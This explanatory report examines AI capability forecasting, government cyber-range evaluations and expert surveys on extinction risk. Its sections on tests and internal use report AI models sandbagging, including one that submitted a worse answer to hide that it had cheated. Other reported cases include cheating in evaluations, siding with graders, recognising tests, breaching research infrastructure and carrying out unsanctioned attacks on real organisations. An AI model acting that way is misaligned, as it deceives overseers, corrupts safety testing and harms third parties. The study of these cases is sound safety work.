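Forecasts mostly concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers give the model text it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Loss has tended to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so they can predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller models.

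In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss record and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan thinks loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning.

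Some of the most detailed public evidence on capability evaluations comes from computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help. A model needs 32 steps to take over one range, The Last Ones, which is small and weakly defended. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

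Companies base precautions on results like these. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

### Jumps that testing caught

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, limited access to a few major technology companies because of the model's hacking ability. The companies were to use it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

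Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measured how well models exploit known flaws, and Anthropic's warning was justified for that skill.

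OpenAI's tests also found a jump in ability before release. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model called Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it rated the model Critical, tightened the safeguards and vetted people who wanted broader access.

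AISI's results for Zero Energy, published on 1 December, support that rating. The time and cost figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

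These cases are good evidence against the view that developers don't know what their systems can do. Both companies detected a large increase in a dangerous ability and took precautions before the public could use the model. But both were looking for hacking ability, which has clear criteria for success and a written threshold. Their success is weaker evidence that developers would detect abilities nobody has thought to list.

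### Abilities that arrive sooner than forecast

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone extrapolating from the earlier trend would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take about seven years.

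People disagree about what caused the jump. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the jump may have surprised outsiders much more than OpenAI's staff. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

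Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave a developer unsure what the model could do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The reverse can also happen. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad capability indices did not. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use a longer output. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as replying to the published graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

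Direct forecasts of ability have also been too low. AISI estimates the length of security tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time human experts need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the second, 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the newer projection too.

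AISI spent five months building and securing the Zero Energy test range, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI specialises in these forecasts and has no model to sell, so commercial optimism is unlikely to explain its mistake.

Researchers have argued about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 some reported "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and small ones lacked entirely. Critics replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that partial credit would show steady improvement. The Last Ones illustrates how both sides could be right. If a model had the same independent chance of completing each of the 32 steps, raising that chance from 90% to 98% would raise its chance of finishing from about 3% to 52%. In AISI's actual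 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. But Claude Opus 4.6 never finished and Mythos Preview finished three times, which matters more to an attacker than the average.

Newer evidence suggests that progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Giving partial credit on tests would help a developer see a jump coming, but only if the tests measured the right ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company could therefore create such an ability without trying to.

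### Tests that draw out too little

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get good work out of it. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed both how difficult a task models could solve and how fast the leading models appeared to improve. AISI estimated a 4.7-month doubling time assuming a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but some attempts at The Last Ones used up to 100 million. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, though AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

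Testing a model only a few times also adds to the uncertainty. If a model failed all 12 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. An ability that works 1% of the time would probably not appear in 12 attempts, but would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300. Users of a popular model can make 300 attempts very quickly.

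Testers may also have the wrong version of the model. Epoch AI traces part of the argument over whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI's first result, three successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, also came from the earlier version. When the institute tested the April version, it finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That rise could be luck, but the April version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved.

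A test also can't show which of two models is better once both score near the maximum. Several benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview had reached this point, and the gap became clear only after researchers released harder ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used a test that was still hard enough to tell the models apart. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the test's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the "Elite" class.

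For some abilities, nobody has a good test. When Epoch AI published its review in June, no benchmark with room for higher scores measured how well models find unknown flaws in source code, one of the two skills in Anthropic's warning. Epoch AI instead used public records, which showed that serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase might be due more to spending than to the model's skill. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI still couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws.

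Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an intruder, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which is sensible for measuring ability but doesn't reflect public use. It found cheating in all of its security evaluations, and a model that gets the answer by an unintended route may lack the skill being tested. AISI still calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

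METR has found similar difficulties with tests of research ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Tests therefore become less precise as models approach the point of concern, which affects the forecasts that matter most for Good's chain of self-designing machines.

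### Systems that recognise a test

A system might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. It would need to recognise the test and have some reason to hide its ability.

Current models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. The agent was asked how much it could learn. Although the institute had taken some precautions against identification, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment doesn't show how often models recognise tests in ordinary use, or that they behave differently when they do.

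Researchers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz discusses a fall in this "verbalized evaluation awareness". The count alone doesn't show whether the model suspects tests less often, which would make its results more trustworthy, or suspects them just as often but writes this down less, which would make the results harder to interpret.

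There is some direct evidence against sandbagging. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used another AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results, though extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable work. The review also caught many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some misconduct. But it depends on the model's written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model makes decisions.

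Evidence from other models gives more reason to be cautious about test results. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed its behaviour sharply depending on what it believed its grader wanted. In the case Anthropic reported, a Mythos model deliberately submitted a worse answer to avoid suspicion. It was hiding that it had cheated, and nothing suggests a longer plan. But whatever the motive, a tester who saw only the score would have underestimated the model's ability.

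Underperformance is especially hard to detect when testers don't already know how well a model can perform. People notice when a model that usually writes good programs suddenly writes bad ones, but they expect a model to fail at something no model has ever done. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but a developer would most need them for new abilities, where there is no earlier performance to compare with.

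### Abilities added after release

A test before release covers the model and the tools that the testers gave it. Customers then connect it to other software, give it more computing power and retrain it for their own purposes. Epoch AI's study of whether AI progress has accelerated suggests that test conditions can affect the results. Three of its four measures showed acceleration. The exception allows models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI thinks this restriction might explain the result, because recent training has not focused on such conditions. A developer who relied on that measure alone could have missed the acceleration.

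Developers of AI models for biology sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on models that design proteins and found it effective, but the protection may not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. So even if a test correctly finds that a released model lacks an ability, a version that someone later retrains might have it.

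This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download and alter. The developers can't then withdraw the copies or monitor what people do with them. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Restricting a closed model therefore delays access to its abilities, but others may soon publish a similar model.

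Monitoring is the main way to notice abilities that a closed model gains after release. OpenAI's monitors for Astra read the model's written reasoning and can call in a security team to interrupt risky activity. AISI has been attacking leading AI companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses, and reports that some problems remain unsolved. Even a perfect monitor covers only one company's systems, so it could miss a danger that arises when products from two companies interact.

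### Use inside the company

AI companies use new models in their own research before anyone outside the company has tested them. According to OpenAI's August statement about Astra, the company was already using the model internally when its tests raised concerns, and it paused the activities that did not meet the new security rules. Governments and outside safety organisations were yet to test the model. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the 17th. The outside test came before public release, but it could not have prevented harm from earlier use inside the company.

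Such harm is possible because a capable model can reach something it shouldn't before it goes on sale. OpenAI publishes reports on misbehaviour by its own AI agents. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to one about a breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July, during an evaluation of hacking skill. The test itself was the dangerous activity, and OpenAI learned what the agents could do from the breach they caused.

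Something similar happened at AISI, a government tester, when AI agents in a routine security evaluation took what the institute calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. It has since strengthened its test environment and says that work remains. In separate simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

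None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, and the organisations discovered and disclosed them. They still cast doubt on the assumption that testing is a safe stage before deployment. If a system were already prepotent when its developer first ran it, testing it could have the same consequences as deploying it.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge how much developers' internal use of AI is speeding up AI research. METR received unusually extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with the data, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant as a whole.

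### What a test could establish about prepotence

Testers can show that a model is able to break into a network by letting it break into one. They can't show in the same way that a system is prepotent, meaning that humanity can't stop it, because a full demonstration would require humanity to fail to stop it. They can only test some of the abilities involved and reason about the rest.

Tests exist for parts of each of the three routes that Critch and Krueger describe. AISI has one benchmark for the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help and another for escaping from a sandbox, and it has run large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people. METR measures the abilities relevant to automating AI research. A strong result on any of these would show that a system had one of the abilities that a route requires, but not that it could keep operating while governments and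 companies tried to shut it down. Similarly, success at Zero Energy doesn't show that a model could beat an alert security team.

A poor test result can be more useful than a good one because it can help show that a system isn't prepotent. The developer has a good argument for this if the system would need a certain ability to become unstoppable and fails an easy test of that ability even when skilled testers do everything they can to help it. In 2024, AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument about hacking. An argument against prepotence has to rule out every route to becoming unstoppable, because a model that can't hack might still persuade people to give it what it needs.

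Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Before April 2026, a developer could have pointed out that no model had finished The Last Ones. By December, two models had beaten a much harder network, so the developer of a similar model would need another reason for confidence. That developer might cite its safeguards or monitors, but Critch and Krueger warn that safety techniques that work on present systems and fail on stronger ones could give a false sense of security.

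A system can also become prepotent without changing, if people come to depend on it. A developer who tested it every month could get the same score each time and not notice that people had lost the ability to switch it off.

Under its rule for hacking, OpenAI tightened security when it could no longer rule out that Astra had a Critical ability, before it had established that Astra had one. A similar rule for prepotence would need a written threshold and tests that a model could fail only if it lacked the dangerous ability. It would also have to apply before the model's first internal use, when the developer has the least evidence about what the model can do.

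## What the people who build AI believe about extinction, and why they differ

A company is unlikely to test whether a model could end humanity unless somebody there takes the possibility seriously. The longest-running evidence on whether AI researchers do is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asked the researchers, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, when AI would reach human level, how fast it would advance and how good or bad the consequences might be. The paper's title describes their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered in 2024, so their replies can't reflect anything they learned from the much stronger models of 2026.

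The 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and its questions about extinction have drawn the most discussion. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) worded these questions differently for different respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people answered the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, giving a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

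In the AI Impacts survey, about 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### What critics object to in these surveys

Critics can point out that fewer than half of the 2023 respondents answered the question that produced the famous 5% median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four versions. Three versions had a median of 5% and the fourth had 10%. One version covered only the next 100 years, but a 5% risk within a century implies at least 5% over all time. This is a good answer to the complaint about sample size, but it doesn't address researchers who never replied to the invitation,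 whose views might be different.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but when asked when every human occupation would become fully automatable, they gave an even chance only by 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the phrasing. Answers to the extinction questions were more consistent, but that may partly be because 5% is a convenient way to write "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". The median is decent evidence that a typical researcher doesn't treat the risk as negligible, but poor evidence that the risk is 5%.

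Other critics note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and think that asking for a probability assumes researchers can predict the future and leaves no room for other worries. A team at University College London instead asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers from more than 90 countries by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, alignment and control in 4.0%, advanced AI in 2.0% and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Together, these last four worries account for at most about a tenth of the answers.

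Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly not concerned about extinction, but the survey question does not support so strong a conclusion. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about election fraud, which is already happening. The two surveys are compatible if most researchers think extinction is possible but seldom think about it. Such a developer could have the absent-minded kind of unawareness that Steele and Stefánsson describe.

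Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey whose organisers complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views among AI researchers. They also found support for the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from a technology tend to be more impressed by it. In a survey at that time of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level AI.

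More recent evidence points to greater alarm. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But a researcher might want a slowdown because of jobs or computer security, without thinking about extinction.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's chain of self-designing machines. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who have the best view of the technology. Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common any of these views is.

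MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see what the rest of the panel thinks and then revise their answers. It asked 272 experts who is vulnerable to various AI risks and who is responsible for dealing with them. It splits responsibility into obligation, capability (having the skills and resources to act) and causal influence (how far an actor contributes to the harm). The experts singled out the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other governance actors, as responsible. Their judgement bears on who ought to be looking for the danger, but it does not show whether the developers agree.

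### Field's survey of why experts disagree

None of those surveys explains why one researcher answers 1% and another 50%. Field (2025) tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking about the beliefs behind the numbers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, but also about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a safety programme in Cambridge. Of these, 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, scored nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then read a short text and scored the statements again. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

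| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
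| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. These respondents evidently think that the strongest warnings go too far but that the subject still deserves attention.

Field identifies two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge, and they put more weight on safety work. These outlooks are clusters of correlated answers. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer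 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must hold some beliefs from each side.

The comparison between professions needs even more caution because the groups seem to be small. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 people. The safety researchers' answers about the off switch are so far from everyone else's that the difference is probably real, but the gap between academics and industry could easily be due to chance.

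### How many experts know the basic ideas

Field's most quoted result concerns instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that very different goals lead systems to use some of the same means. The abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" it. A table later in the paper puts 63% in the categories "never heard of it" and "heard of it". The remaining 37% must have known at least something about it, which is hard to reconcile with the 21% in the abstract.

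Respondents chose from a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well". The 63% chose one of the first two options, the 21% chose one of the last two, and the other 16% chose "know a little".

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
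| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The abstract is therefore wrong. At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and the share is higher if any of the other 63% knew only the name. Even so, a third of these experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, which the leading AI companies employ teams to work on.

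People can have an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and many of them can't have known that name. Field's questions measure how much people have read of one particular literature, and are a weak guide to whether an idea has ever occurred to them.

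### Whether unfamiliarity causes low concern

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. In the data, people who knew the research better tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to expect AIs to be tools without goals (29% against 41%). They were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

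The influence could easily run the other way. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about safety and learn its vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. Safety researchers are an extreme case, since they learn the terms at work and probably chose that work because they were worried. A few of them could produce much of the pattern. Suppose that 25 people in the survey knew scalable oversight well, that eight of them were safety researchers and that none of those eight trusted the off switch. The 15% who did trust it would be about four people, all among the other 17, or 24% of that group. Leaving out the safety researchers would then shrink the gap between people who knew the idea and people who didn't from 26 points to about 17.

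The survey software assigned the readings at random, so they directly tested whether information changes minds. Some respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem. Others read an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents liked Russell's text best. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

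This is weak evidence against the simplest version of Field's explanation, in which sceptics need only hear the argument. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity with the argument. Some written comments suggest that readers had heard the argument and thought it was bad. One respondent objected that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest physically meaningful length.

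The influence probably runs in both directions, and neither effect looks large in these data. Some people know the arguments and are not persuaded, including the most prominent sceptic in the field.

### Yann LeCun and others who reject the danger

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start his own company. Hinton and Bengio came to fear that AI could end humanity. LeCun thinks they are wrong, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the probability of doom as below 0.01%.

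LeCun made one of his main arguments in a 2019 *Scientific American* article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people associate intelligence with a desire to dominate because humans have both, but that humans got this desire by evolving as a social species. Machines did not evolve by competing to survive, so they saw no reason to expect the desire in machines unless somebody puts it there. LeCun often adds that the smartest people are rarely the ones who seek power.

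Russell replied in an online debate the same year that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because a machine whose job is to fetch the coffee can't do that once it is off. LeCun answered that someone would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. His confidence rests partly on developers knowing what they are building and designing it sensibly, but they may not foresee how powerful it will be. He also assumes that developers choose a system's aims, yet the late version of OpenAI's o3 learned through training to side with its grader, although nobody had decided that it should.

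LeCun has also argued for years that language models are a dead end. He says they don't understand the physical world, can't really plan and know less about how things behave than a house cat does. He wants to replace them with systems that predict the results of their actions and pursue objectives under built-in constraints, and he expects engineers to make such systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. His claim about language models now looks wrong about intellectual work, since the models of 2026 carry out research and train other models. It has been more accurate about physical skill, which a system would need if it had to keep its own power stations running.

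The comparison with jet engines is stronger, but it has the same limit as Decker's comparison with aviation safety, because engineers can learn from failures only while people can still switch the AI systems off. LeCun expects progress to be slow enough for engineers to learn this way, but that depends on his view of what current methods can do.

He might be right that the danger is tiny, but putting it below 0.01% requires great confidence in the argument. If there were a 5% chance that his reasoning was seriously flawed, and a 10% risk of extinction in that case, the overall risk would be about 0.5%, or 50 times his upper limit.

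Other AI developers have shared LeCun's view. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep-learning team and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He had considered the idea and dismissed it as absurdly premature.

### What developers in China have said

Much less is on record about what the builders of China's leading models believe. DeepSeek, one of the best known of these companies, seldom comments in public. Chen Deli, one of its senior researchers, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was very positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He was speaking about AI taking over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and did not predict extinction.

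The eminent Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Hinton and Bengio about managing extreme AI risks. Neither was running a leading laboratory at the time. When American companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese response was hostile. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China described the campaign as a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese developer could hold that opinion of American motives and still be very worried about the next training run, so nobody can safely attribute any one view of the danger to China's developers.

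### What happened when Jacob Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that senior people use milder words in press interviews than in private. He told CNN that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent scared him, but that today's models didn't.

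Others in the industry backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Anna Wang, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the episode as part of a growing alarm inside the industry.

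Some people who build AI have estimated the risk of extinction. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his estimate "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* gives estimates from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

| Person | Work | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
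|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no period given |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leading to extinction |
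| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | 10% is "reasonable" | AI causing extinction |
| Yann LeCun | Formerly Meta | Below 0.01% | "Doom", which has no single definition |

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who supported Coxon, didn't know what probability he put on literal extinction, but he called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways it could go badly.

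These statements are the best evidence that people inside the leading companies know of the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of how many do. Coxon's post reached tens of millions of readers, and people who agreed with it had more reason to reply than colleagues who thought it overwrought. The surveys don't show how many either, because most of their respondents are published researchers at universities, and none of the surveys draws a random sample of the few thousand people who train the most powerful models. Perhaps the closest thing to a count is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI outrunning people's ability to control it.

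### Why a builder might underrate the danger

Psychologists have documented several habits of mind that could lead capable developers to discount an extinction risk. Nearly all of this research is about people who don't build AI making other kinds of decisions, so it offers possible explanations but can't show that any particular developer is biased.

People overestimate their influence over events when they take an active part in them, which psychologists call the illusion of control. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others were assigned one. When Langer later asked what they would sell for, those who had chosen wanted more than $8 on average and the others about $2, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. AI developers make thousands of choices about a model, so they may naturally feel more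 in control of the result than they are. This may be why a third of Field's respondents thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, or they may have been thinking of the software they used every day.

People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Yudkowsky's chapter on cognitive biases describes a study in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Most people picture one exhausted bird and base their offer on that image. A developer who judges extinction in the same way might give it little more weight than a serious industrial accident, and recklessly accept odds of extinction that would be tolerable only for such an accident.

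People also find it hard to stop something they chose to start. Barry Staw found in the 1970s that business students put more money into a failing division if they had made the first investment themselves than if someone else had. An AI company that has spent years and many billions of dollars on one approach has a similar motive to read ambiguous test results as a reason to continue. Optimism makes stopping even harder. Neil Weinstein found that students on average rated themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer various misfortunes, which can't be true of the whole class. AI companies may make the same error. If each one believes that it is more careful than its rivals and should therefore stay ahead of them, most of them are mistaken.

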